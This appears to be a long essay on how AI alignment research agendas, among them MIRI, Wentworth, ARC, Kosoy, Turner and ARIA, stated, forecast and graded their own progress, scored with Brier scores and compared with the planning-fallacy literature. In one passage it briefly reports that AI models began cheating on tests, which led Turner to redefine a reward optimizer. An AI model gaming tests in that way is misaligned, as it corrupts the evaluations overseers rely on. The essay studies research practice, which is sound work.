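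SAILS seems to show some of the signs of progress that ARIA listed in its 2024 call. The interviews fit the requirement to understand customers, and the partners could provide the "credible deployment path" that ARIA wanted. ARIA also asked for a series of test problems of increasing difficulty and for ways of measuring whether a controller improves on current practice. The models might supply the test problems, but the page does not mention any such measures. SAILS seems to have done the useful preparation expected of a first phase. It was not meant to show that a gatekeeper works, and ARIA dropped the phase that would have tested this.

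### What happened to the old milestones

ARIA did better at stating its aims beforehand than any of the researchers in the earlier sections, and several of those aims were ones it could fail to meet. But it changed its plans before the main results were due, so most of the milestones it replaced could not yet have been graded. It dropped the choice of applications due in July 2026 before that month, and it stopped the machine-learning award before anyone had agreed milestones for it.

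ARIA kept the tools teams' contracts, funding and objectives, but two of their published milestones no longer made sense because they depended on a machine-learning organisation that was never created. That organisation was to approve the software requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. Ammann lists maintenance of the code after the programme ends among her open questions.

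Her thesis summarises the original aim in a sentence and links to the first version. An appendix matches the old areas to the new ones and records that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, but it does not review the old milestones or show which were on schedule. The numbering can also mislead anyone who tries to check them, because "Technical Area 2" used to mean machine learning and now means applications.

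The programme's funding is also hard to trace. ARIA has now awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Together with the £18 million for tools, the earlier budgets for software and social questions, and the first phases of the other two areas, this brings the total to £65 million, excluding funding for the theorists. ARIA still describes the programme as backed by £59 million. The calls gave maximum amounts, so actual spending may have been lower, and some of the £18 million may have been reallocated again. Ammann's thesis gives no budget by area that would explain the difference.

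ARIA explained its changes openly and quickly, and they greatly affected the plan. But the fifth check is whether a miss changed the plan, and ARIA's plan changed without one. ARIA did not say that the machine-learning area had succeeded, or that it had largely failed, as Soares wrote of MIRI's research.

### The case for redirecting money early

ARIA defends this way of working in *Term-limited by design* (2026). Its programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, so that they have to act decisively. ARIA expects them to cut projects that are not working and put more into promising ones. Dalrymple said he valued being able to change direction before he had complete information.

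The argument is strong in this case because, if general AI models were going to acquire most of the necessary abilities by themselves, the £18 million would have bought very little. Continuing just to get a clear grade in 2027 would have been a poor use of public money, and if a funder punished directors for changing course, they would soon stop doing it.

The argument against replacing targets before they fall due is that the funder never has to find out whether its judgment was good. ARIA's stated reason, rapid progress in AI, makes this worse because it has been true for years, and almost any programme in the field could cite it when a target starts to look difficult. Directors also serve short terms, so the one who set a target may have left by the time it is due. Dalrymple's final targets were for the end of 2027, and he stepped down more than a year and a half earlier.

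These arguments are compatible. ARIA was probably right to stop the award, but it could still have published a page listing each old milestone, its status when it was dropped, and the director's guess at whether the team would have met it. For the machine-learning area, ARIA might only have written that no team had started. For applications, it could have reported how many of the nine teams were ready to build something. ARIA must have had a view on this, since it was choosing which teams might deserve an extension.

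The new plan has fewer dates than the old one. Ammann defines success during the programme as "credible proof points", applications that show what AI can do with formal proofs on important systems, along with the tools that make those applications possible. Her only deadline is the programme's end in 2027, and she says she will regularly reconsider what counts as ambitious. Ammann's thesis made failure harder to see, unlike ARC's latest change of criteria, which made it easier.

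The cybersecurity projects may make up for some of this. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks teams to state which attacks their software should withstand, prove the key security properties by machine, and work in eight-week cycles. Separate testers then try to break each system. If they get in by an attack that the proof was supposed to rule out, the builders have failed at something they promised beforehand, and neither they nor the programme director will have decided the result.

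## Scoring the forecasts researchers made about their own agendas

ARIA withdrew many of its targets before their deadlines, so nobody knows whether it would have met them. Several forecasts about the other agendas have come due, but they are too few to show how well any researcher predicts their own progress. Only two have both a numerical probability and a known outcome.

### Calibration and the Brier score

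If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance each, about 70% of them will happen. Checking this takes a lot of forecasts, but the Brier score can grade a single one. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the squared difference between that and the stated probability. A 40% forecast of something that did not happen scores

(0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

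If the event had happened, the score would have been 0.36, where lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores higher than that would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The score rewards honesty. Suppose a researcher privately gives her project a 40% chance but tells donors 70%. If her private estimate is right, she can expect a score of

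0.4 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.33,

whereas the truth would have earned her 0.24 on average.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards a forecaster for telling likely successes from likely failures, which calibration alone does not. If four of ten projects succeed, a forecaster who gave all ten a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another forecaster who gave 80% to the four that succeeded and 10% to the rest was a little too cautious, but she scores 0.022 and her forecasts would be much more useful to a funder.

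### The forecasts so far

The table lists forecasts that researchers made about their own programmes, provided they published them before the outcome and gave a date or a probability. Kosoy is missing because she gave neither for any of her research problems. Where Turner revised a probability, the table uses his last figure.

| Who and when | Forecast | Probability | Due | Outcome by October 2026 | Who decided |
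|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2017 | Progress of 3 on decision theory, on MIRI's scale of 1 to 5 | None | End of 2017 | Right: 3 | MIRI |
| Soares, 2017 | Progress of 1 on capable agents that people can trust with a task | None | End of 2017 | Too low: 4 | MIRI |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Algorithms for finding abstractions are ready to demonstrate | None | June 2022 | Missed | Wentworth |
| Wentworth, 2022 | Core concepts are settled | None | About the end of 2024 | Missed | Readers, from his 2025 account |
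| Wentworth, 2022 | The field converges on decoding the internal language of networks | 40% | End of 2024 at the latest | Did not happen. Score: 0.16 | Wentworth, without mentioning the forecast |
| Turner, 2023 | Adding and subtracting activations can change a language model's values | 65% | None | Happened, if "values" includes sentiment. Score: 0.12 | Turner |
| Byrnes, 2024 | A paper for a neuroscience journal | "Probably" | Spring 2025 | Apparently missed | Readers, from his 2025 review |
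| Neyman, 2025 | Results on random networks are ready to publish | None | "Coming months" | Largely met in May 2026 | Anyone can check |
| ARC, 2022 | Significant progress on formalising and checking explanations | None | Mid-2023 | Too vague, but probably missed | Nobody officially |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2021 | Significant progress towards solving ELK or seeing why it is hard | "Optimistic" | End of 2022 | Too vague | Nobody |
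| Christiano, 2021 | Major progress on ELK | 25% | December 2022 | No verdict in ARC's later overviews | Only ARC could |
| ARIA, 2025 | The machine-learning organisation approves the software requirements | None | May 2026 | Void, because ARIA never created the organisation | ARIA |
| Wentworth, 2021 | Alignment has a workable paradigm | None | About December 2026 | Open | |
| ARIA, 2025 | The software for the tools area is finished | None | August or September 2027 | Open | |
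| Wentworth, 2022 | The theory works in practice | None | About the end of 2029 | Open | |
| Wentworth, 2021 | The plan works before AGI | Above 50%, lowered to below 50% in 2024 | When AGI arrives | Open | |
| Christiano, 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time | About 10% | When AI broadly surpasses people | Open | |
| Christiano, 2021 | ELK has a worst-case solution | About 50% | None | Open | |
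| Christiano, 2021 | He finds an alignment strategy with no plausible story of disastrous failure | 25–50% | None | Open | |
| Turner, 2023 | Editing by activations works on agents that play Atari games | 80% | None | Open | |
| Turner, 2023 | It does at least as well as a more elaborate edit | 60% | None | Open | |

Eight of the 21 forecasts have resolved, and in five of these the forecaster or his own organisation judged the outcome. Four of the eight were promises to produce a piece of work by a certain time. Only Neyman's work arrived on schedule, and his deadline, "coming months", was the loosest of the four.

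The two Brier scores average 0.14, much better than guessing, but that average depends on which of Turner's forecasts is counted. He revised his probability for the claim about language models twice. His first figure, 60%, would have scored 0.16. His second, 35%, would have scored 0.42 and raised the average to 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. A forecaster who revises a probability should therefore say in advance which version counts, or accept the average over the whole period. Turner's last revision also drew on his own unpublished results, so it was partly a report on work already done.

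Some of the open forecasts will reveal little even when they resolve. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so Christiano's even odds on a solution to ELK can neither help nor hurt his record. The same applies to Wentworth's "~5 years" for a paradigm if he meant that one was as likely as not to exist by then. Wentworth's "better than a 50/50 chance" is hardly more informative. If he meant 55%, he will score 0.20 for success and 0.30 for failure. Christiano's 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals is a much stronger claim, which will score 0.01 if ARC fails and 0.81 if it succeeds.

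Other expectations have neither a date nor a probability but are still informative to follow. In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth expected selection theorems to be the next big piece after abstraction, and to "ride that train most of the way to the destination". In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he wrote that singular learning theory probably had the right picture for this part of the problem, and that the people already working on it were heading in the right direction. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, described the same part as much more wide open than the study of physical systems. This can't be scored as a missed forecast, because "most of the way" could take decades, but after four years the work he had expected to carry most of the plan was the part he understood least.

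### What ten forecasts could establish

Suppose a researcher makes ten independent forecasts at 70% each and is perfectly calibrated. The share that come true will average 70%, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points. Five or fewer of the ten will come true about 15% of the time, which would make her look overconfident when she isn't. Now suppose that a second researcher also says 70%, but her events really happen only half the time. She will still get seven or more right about 17% of the time and look well calibrated or better.

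A researcher would need 84 forecasts to bring the standard error down to five percentage points. Wentworth has published roughly one probability about his own agenda for every two yearly reviews, and at that rate he would need more than 150 years.

The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts by one person about one agenda rarely are. Wentworth's demonstration, core concepts and overall plan all depend on whether his theory of abstraction is right. If it is wrong, all three will probably fail because of that one mistake. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth added several expectations to his 40% forecast. As the field converged, he expected more discussion of strategies that read and write a network's internal language and of which goals that language can express, and less interest in complicated training schemes. Scoring these separately would count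 the same guess several times.

Statisticians can correct for this if they know how strongly the outcomes are related. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the standard error for n forecasts at probability p is

√(p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If the outcomes of ten forecasts made at 70% have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the share that come true is 34 percentage points, compared with 14 if the outcomes are independent. The ten forecasts then provide about as much information as two independent ones. Nobody knows the right correlation for a research agenda, but even 0.2 would raise the standard error to 24 points.

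Combining several researchers' forecasts helps less than it would if the outcomes were independent. Christiano and his colleagues considered one of their central problems essentially equivalent to Wentworth's, so a discovery that made one agenda succeed might make the other succeed too. Most of these agendas are also supposed to succeed before AGI arrives, so if it comes early, they will all run out of time at once.

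The maze project shows that researchers can collect many forecasts quickly. TurnTrout published a list of questions with blanks for 45 percentages, more than twice the number of forecasts in the table above. But many of the questions overlapped, and one reader expressed a single opinion about the mouse in four answers. The reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese closer to the top-right square in a straight line, and 92% when the distance was measured in steps. The same reader gave 82% and 80% for a similar pair of questions about the top-right region.

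The team's own answers would have been the largest set of numerical forecasts in any of the cases, but Turner does not appear to have published the retrospective he promised.

### How well people predict their own work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, even when one knows that similar work has run late before. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, with 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

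Students were still too optimistic when asked for probabilities. In *It's About Time* (1995), Buehler, Griffin and Ross describe students who gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13% had finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. A 99% forecast that turns out wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible.

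The 1994 experiments also suggest why people make this mistake. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly imagined the steps ahead and seldom mentioned earlier projects. When they did recall being late, they tended to blame causes that seemed unlikely to recur. The bias disappeared when the experimenters had them connect their past experience to the task at hand. People predicting how long somebody else would take were not too optimistic; if anything, they overestimated the time.

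Wentworth's reasoning partly fits this description. He blamed MIRI's slow progress on its choice of questions, and his own first missed deadline on conferences and other work he could cut back. Both explanations may be correct, but they let him set aside his two best pieces of evidence about how long such research takes.

In *The Plan*, Wentworth expected to need less than 12 months to put together the best available system in an emergency, but budgeted 18 to 24 months to cover the planning fallacy, safety margins and some trial and error. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he calls his eight-year estimate an "inside view" and his more cautious odds an "outside view". Psychologists usually reserve "outside view" for an estimate based on how long comparable projects took. Wentworth names no comparable projects, so his version is closer to an inside view with a margin added.

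The margins were sensible judging by the thesis experiment, in which students took 55.5/33.9 ≈ 1.64 times as long as they had predicted. Multiplying Wentworth's estimates by the same factor turns 12 months into about 20 months and eight years into about 13 years, which is within the 10 to 15 years he gave as his median for AGI.

The same correction would not have made his forecast about algorithms accurate. It would have moved the deadline from the middle of 2022 to about the end of that year, and three years later he still had no such demonstration to report. Students starting a thesis know it can be finished because other students finish theirs, but Wentworth did not know whether the algorithms he wanted existed in a usable form. Multiplying a time estimate cannot account for a step that might never be finished.

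Studies of working scientists are a closer comparison, although they come from medicine and economics. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked lead investigators to give probabilities for outcomes of their own trials and later scored the answers.

| What the investigators forecast about their own trial | Average Brier score |
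|---|---|
| The main result will be positive | 0.25 |
| The trial will recruit enough patients | 0.38 |
| The trial will finish on time | 0.52 |

The investigators' forecasts on the scientific question were no better than answering 50% every time, and their forecasts about finishing on time were far worse. Their score of 0.52 on the latter is what someone would get by giving a 72% chance to things that never happen. About one in six of the investigators who received the survey replied, and those who did may not be typical. Still, they were experienced researchers running a familiar kind of project, with a written protocol and a known number of patients to recruit, and someone trying to define what an agent is has none of these advantages.

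Specialist knowledge does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked researchers to forecast the results of attempts to repeat published experiments. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five completed repeats did, and the forecasters who knew most about the topic were less accurate. However, five experiments are a very small sample.

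Researchers forecast better in some settings. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had academic experts forecast how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. The experts were predicting somebody else's experiment, over a short period, and the outcome was an unambiguous number. The maze questions shared most of these features, all of which are missing from questions like "will the plan work?"

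### Whether theory arrives on time and applications arrive late

In 2022 Wentworth thought his theory was ahead of schedule and his applications slightly behind. This may not be the general pattern in foundational research, even though a theorist can work alone at a whiteboard while an application has to work on a real network. Students in experiments on the planning fallacy underestimated how long almost every kind of task would take, so if the fallacy applies here, theory should be late too.

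The resolved forecasts fit the planning fallacy better. Wentworth's core concepts, which are pure theory, were a year overdue by the end of 2025. ARC probably missed its forecast about formalising and checking explanations, which was also about theory. By contrast, Turner's method for changing a network's behaviour is an application, and other researchers soon used it widely on language models.

Part of the apparent difference between theory and applications may come from who does the grading. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that theory had "zoomed along surprisingly quickly", but only he could compare its speed with his expectations. Anyone could see that the algorithms were missing, because there was nothing to demonstrate. Even if both kinds of work had been equally late, a researcher who graded theory by feel and applications by whether they ran could still have reported that only the applications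 were behind.

A more useful distinction may be between finishing work that mostly exists and finding something new. When Neyman said that the results on random networks would soon be ready, he already had experiments and the sketch of a proof. Kosoy already had the results for her bandit paper when she promised it, and she delivered it. Byrnes also had his material, but his journal paper apparently didn't appear. Forecasts did worse when they set a date for an idea that nobody had yet had. Wentworth did not produce his algorithms and core concepts on time, and ARC probably didn't find a way to formalise explanations on time either.

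## How the self-grades compare

A researcher can forecast badly and still report the result honestly. The Brier score measures only the forecasting, while the five checks mostly cover the reporting. None of the eight cases passes all five checks.

### The eight cases against the five checks

| Case | Aim stated beforehand? | Could it fail? | Did the review return to it? | Did they explain misses? | Did a miss change the plan? |
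|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 directions | Partly. It published the themes after more than a year of work. | No. It named no result and no date. | Yes. The 2020 post quotes the themes and the optimism of 2019. | Partly. The work was too slow, but Soares did not know why. | Yes. MIRI stopped treating it as its main research. |
| Wentworth | Yes. He published dated forecasts in 2021 and 2022. | Yes. By mid-2022 he would either have a demonstration or not. | Partly. He reported the missing demonstration but passed over later deadlines. | Partly. He blamed conferences for one miss but could not say why the image editor failed. | Partly. He gave up on a shared paradigm but kept working on abstraction. |
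| ARC on ELK | Yes. It published its test and forecasts in 2021. | Partly. A counterexample defeats a proposal, but no number of them defeats the agenda. | No. Its later overviews leave out the forecasts. | Partly. It explained why proposals failed, but not what became of the forecasts. | Partly. It moved to heuristic explanations without linking this to a missed forecast. |
| ARC on heuristic explanations | Yes. It published its criteria and a forecast for mid-2023. | Partly. An estimator can now visibly lose to sampling, but the general principle cannot. | Partly. The 2026 paper reports where the algorithm loses, but the overviews skip the old forecast. | Partly. It answered Matolcsi's objections, but did not discuss the forecast. | Yes. It put its general formal language aside. |
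| Kosoy | Yes. She published lists of problems in 2018 and 2023. | Partly. Readers can refute her conjectures, but no problem has a deadline. | Yes. Her review entry updates most of the list. | Yes. She named the main defect and conceded a false conjecture. | Partly. She replaced faulty definitions but kept the agenda. |
| Turner on shard theory | Partly. He published the claims, but not his team's forecasts about the mouse. | Partly. The claim about reward could fail, but a "frame" hardly can. | Partly. He graded the theory as a whole, not claim by claim. | Partly. He explained why he withdrew one argument, but the team called a failed prediction an artefact. | Partly. He narrowed the claim about reward. |
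| Byrnes | Yes. His last two reviews built on published plans. | No. Apart from one journal paper, any year of serious work would meet his aims. | Partly. He reported on the main plan but left out the paper. | Yes. He gave three reasons for his slow year. | Partly. He kept the overall plan but narrowed the next steps. |
| ARIA | Yes. It published budgets and deadlines. | Yes. Teams would either have pilots running by the end of 2027 or not. | Partly. It matched old areas to new ones but did not review the milestones. | Does not apply. It changed course before the main results were due. | Does not apply, for the same reason. |

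Adding up the marks would be misleading because the later checks depend on the earlier ones. Byrnes, for example, promised very little for one year but still gets full credit for explaining why it was slow.

Wentworth and ARIA set the clearest targets, but neither fully revisited them. Kosoy and MIRI did revisit their aims, which had no deadlines. This pattern may be a coincidence, since there are only eight cases. Kosoy risked little by revisiting a list with no deadlines to miss, but MIRI revisited its aims to announce that it had largely failed.

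A fair reader could change several marks, and ARIA's are the most debatable. It offered £18 million for a machine-learning organisation and ended up with none, which a strict reader could call a miss. But ARIA explained that decision and changed its plan, so counting it as a miss would give ARIA one of the best rows in the table. Wentworth's last mark could be a "no", because abstraction has been his main subject since 2021. Turner's could be a "yes", because *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes the work descended from shard theory as "now more of an empirical ML agenda". But he did not cite a failed prediction as his reason for turning to practical work.

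### Dates, institutions and secrecy

Dates mainly help readers notice a miss that the researcher doesn't mention. Readers can work out from Wentworth's posts that his core concepts are overdue. They can't tell whether Kosoy is late, because her list of problems has no dates. But a problem stays on her list until someone solves it, whereas people easily forget a deadline that passes without comment.

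Individuals often graded themselves more bluntly than institutions did. Wentworth called the image editor a major mistake, and Byrnes wrote that he hated his own favourite design, while MIRI's newsletter was milder than the announcement it followed. But institutions have colleagues who can intervene and former employees who can speak freely. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping an award that Dalrymple had designed, and Matolcsi published his doubts about ARC after more than a year there. Someone who works alone or with one close collaborator has few such people.

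Publishing research also lets outsiders correct it. Reviewers found the gaps in Wentworth's theorems, and a commenter refuted Kosoy's conjecture. MIRI's private research received no such corrections. MIRI's grade for that research is the harshest of the eight self-grades and the hardest to check.

Some researchers kept their criteria and others replaced them. Keeping a criterion is not always better. ARC never withdrew its worst-case test for ELK, but it stopped pursuing most of the ideas it had tested. Replacing a criterion can be an improvement, as it was when ARC adopted the aim of predicting a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling, but outsiders may not learn the reason. The 2024 survey describes ARC's aim as predicting when any model will "act up". A year later, Arb Research described the new aim without explaining the change.

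### Was the criterion wrong, or did the researcher miss it?

A criterion is wrong if it no longer serves its purpose, for example because a useless method can satisfy it or a good method cannot. A criterion may still be sound if a researcher failed to meet it. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the reason for changing the criterion would still apply if the researcher had met it.

Suppose a researcher promised an algorithm that would find eight of ten concepts planted in an image classifier, but it found three, and she now wants a different target. She might object that a program could find all ten by listing every possible pattern. This shows that the criterion was wrong, and it would have shown the same thing if her algorithm had found all ten. She might instead object that planted concepts are artificial. She knew this when she made the promise, and would probably have ignored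 it after a success. She may be right about that too, but readers should still count the three out of ten as a miss.

Two revisions clearly pass this test, because the original criteria needed changing regardless of how the research was going. Neyman's first draft of the matching sampling principle let an explanation contain the answer, so a useless estimator could have met it. Kosoy's requirement that agents quickly learn any world with a short description was impossible to meet, because no agent can quickly guess a random password.

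ARC's decision to set aside the goal of a general formal language looks more like a failure to reach the goal. Matolcsi says that attempts to create one had not got very far, but that lack of progress does not show that the goal was mistaken.

Turner revised his claim about reward twice. He first limited it to training methods without planning. His argument had never covered the other methods, so the original claim was too broad regardless of what the experiments showed. Later, after models had begun to cheat on tests, he changed his definition of a reward optimizer to require that it also try to influence the reward signal. The old definition was ambiguous, but he might never have tightened it if models hadn't cheated, so a fair reader could consider this revision justified or not.

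ARIA dropped the machine-learning award because it expected general AI models to make the work unnecessary. That reason would have applied even to a team ahead of schedule, so the change fits neither description.

One weakness of the test is that people look harder for flaws after a disappointing result. The psychologist Richard Lucas describes an example in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* by Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021). In a study of what extraverts enjoy, he and a colleague excluded participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds misunderstanding a compelling explanation, but says they would never have looked for it if the results had turned out as they wanted. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by writing down, before they see the result, what would show that the criterion is bad.

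### How often scientists admit that they have lost confidence

Lucas was contributing to the Loss-of-Confidence Project, in which Rohrer and colleagues studied how scientists come to doubt their own findings. The project began after the psychologist Dana Carney publicly disowned her well-known result about "power poses".

The organisers first invited psychologists to write a public statement about a finding they no longer trusted. The finding had to be the main result of a published study, and the contributor had to take responsibility for the error. Researchers who had lost confidence only because others could not replicate the result did not qualify. The project's website received about 4,700 page views, but researchers submitted only 13 statements. Seven described some form of p-hacking, such as trying several analyses or measures and reporting those that favoured the hypothesis. Other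 errors were simpler. Julia Strand had reported that watching a pulsing circle made speech less tiring to follow, but later found that a programming mistake had produced the effect by delaying the timer in the condition without the circle.

The organisers also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% were unsure whether they had. The organisers asked those who had lost confidence about the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17% (about 24 of roughly 139 people) said their loss of confidence was on the public record.

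The others could give several reasons for staying silent. Some probably matter more in foundational alignment research than in psychology, and others less.

| Reason for not going public | Share who gave it | Likely importance in foundational alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% | Greater, because experiments rarely settle the question |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% | Greater for small agendas that few people follow |
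| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% | Smaller for people who work alone |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% | Smaller, because researchers can post on LessWrong |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% | Similar, as there is no standard way to close an agenda |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% | Hard to say |

The percentages may not apply to alignment. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and academic mailing lists, and warn that the sample is not representative. People who already cared about errors in science may have been more likely to answer. The survey also asked about single findings, and giving up on one paper is a much smaller loss than giving up on an agenda after five years. Still, the gap between private doubt and public admission is so large that a researcher's silence is very weak evidence that they are still confident.

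Rohrer and colleagues also argue that researchers who are willing to admit errors don't necessarily make more of them. MIRI's verdict therefore doesn't show that its research was worse than that of a group that has never announced a failure.

Where a correction appears also matters. In 2013 two of the contributors reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. They corrected this the following year, but a German newspaper repeated the original finding in 2018 because the journalist did not know about the correction. Kosoy and Turner avoided this problem by adding notes to the original report and essay, where readers of the old claim will find them.

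### What pushes a grade up or down

Money is the most obvious reason to grade generously. Soares reported "steady progress" to MIRI's donors during a fundraiser, a year before he announced that the work had largely failed. He may have believed it, but he was writing to people whose support MIRI needed. Small agendas are especially exposed, since a team with one funder could lose its whole income by disappointing that funder. The 2024 survey lists only one funder, and $60,000 in announced funding, for a team that includes Alex Altair and does roughly the work of two full-time researchers.

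Recruiting has a similar effect. Neyman described ARC's fastest progress in years in a post that invited job applications. But needing staff can also lead researchers to stress how much remains undone. Kosoy said that her bottleneck is a shortage of competent researchers, which is both a modest report on her progress and an argument for hiring.

Concern for reputation can raise or lower the grades researchers give themselves. They want others to think their theories are good, but on LessWrong they also gain respect by admitting mistakes. Readers praised MIRI's humility when it changed its strategy, and posts about failure are common enough to have a familiar format. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, an organiser reports that a programme of up to five weeks on the hardest part of alignment attracted 298 applicants but "went wrong a lot, largely due to fixable mistakes".

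A community that rewards researchers for admitting mistakes will get more admissions, but mostly of mistakes that don't threaten their current work, such as fixable ones or ones in abandoned projects. Many of the frankest admissions in the eight cases are of this kind. MIRI was giving up the 2017 research directions as its main work when it said they had largely failed, and Wentworth had already stopped building the image editor. Turner's criticism of his power-seeking theorems even supports his later view of reward.

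Admissions about work in progress are more convincing because the researcher has more to lose by making them. Byrnes is still working on both his ideas for a solution, and he says both have severe problems. Winer called part of ARC's plan "half-baked" while ARC was pursuing it, and Christiano gave ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance just after he returned to lead the organization.

### Agendas that ended without a review

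In all eight cases, someone involved published some kind of verdict, which many agendas lack. Researchers who quietly moved on to other work left much less to examine.

The best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment project, although it was mostly experimental. According to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it aimed to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI abandoned the project. The project would have done well on the first two checks because it had a deadline and a demanding goal, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a review of the team's progress. In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor.

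The same survey lists Science of Evals, an effort to make tests of AI systems more rigorous, in its "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. Arb Research doesn't record whether anyone reviewed the agenda when it ended. The survey also lists Conjecture, a company whose agenda is called Cognitive Software, among organisations that were still active but had published no technical safety work that year. Outsiders can't tell how Conjecture's agenda is going.

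These lists are not complete. *Methodology*, which explains how Arb Research compiled the survey, says the team checked most of the silent and inactive agendas with people involved in them. But the team admits that it mostly finds work that is already easy to write up. An agenda's absence from the survey is even weaker evidence that work on it has stopped. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Byrnes pointed out that the survey had left him out after including him the year before, although he was still working on his agenda.

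The missing agendas make researchers look more candid than they are. They probably also make the research look more successful than it is. Suppose that 30 of 100 agendas are going well and 70 badly, and that 60% of the first group have published reviews but only 20% of the second. Readers will see 18 favorable reviews and 14 unfavorable ones, so 56% of the reviews will describe success even though only 30% of the agendas are going well. Published reviews could instead understate success if failures make more interesting posts, but in the psychology survey most people who had lost confidence in a finding kept their doubts to themselves.

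ARC's work on ELK shows how easily a case can be missed. ARC stopped pursuing most of its original ideas without grading its forecasts. Readers can still follow what happened, mainly because ARC published so much at the start and stayed active afterwards. To get a fairer sample, a researcher would start with an old list of agendas, such as the 2023 survey, and look for a verdict on each.
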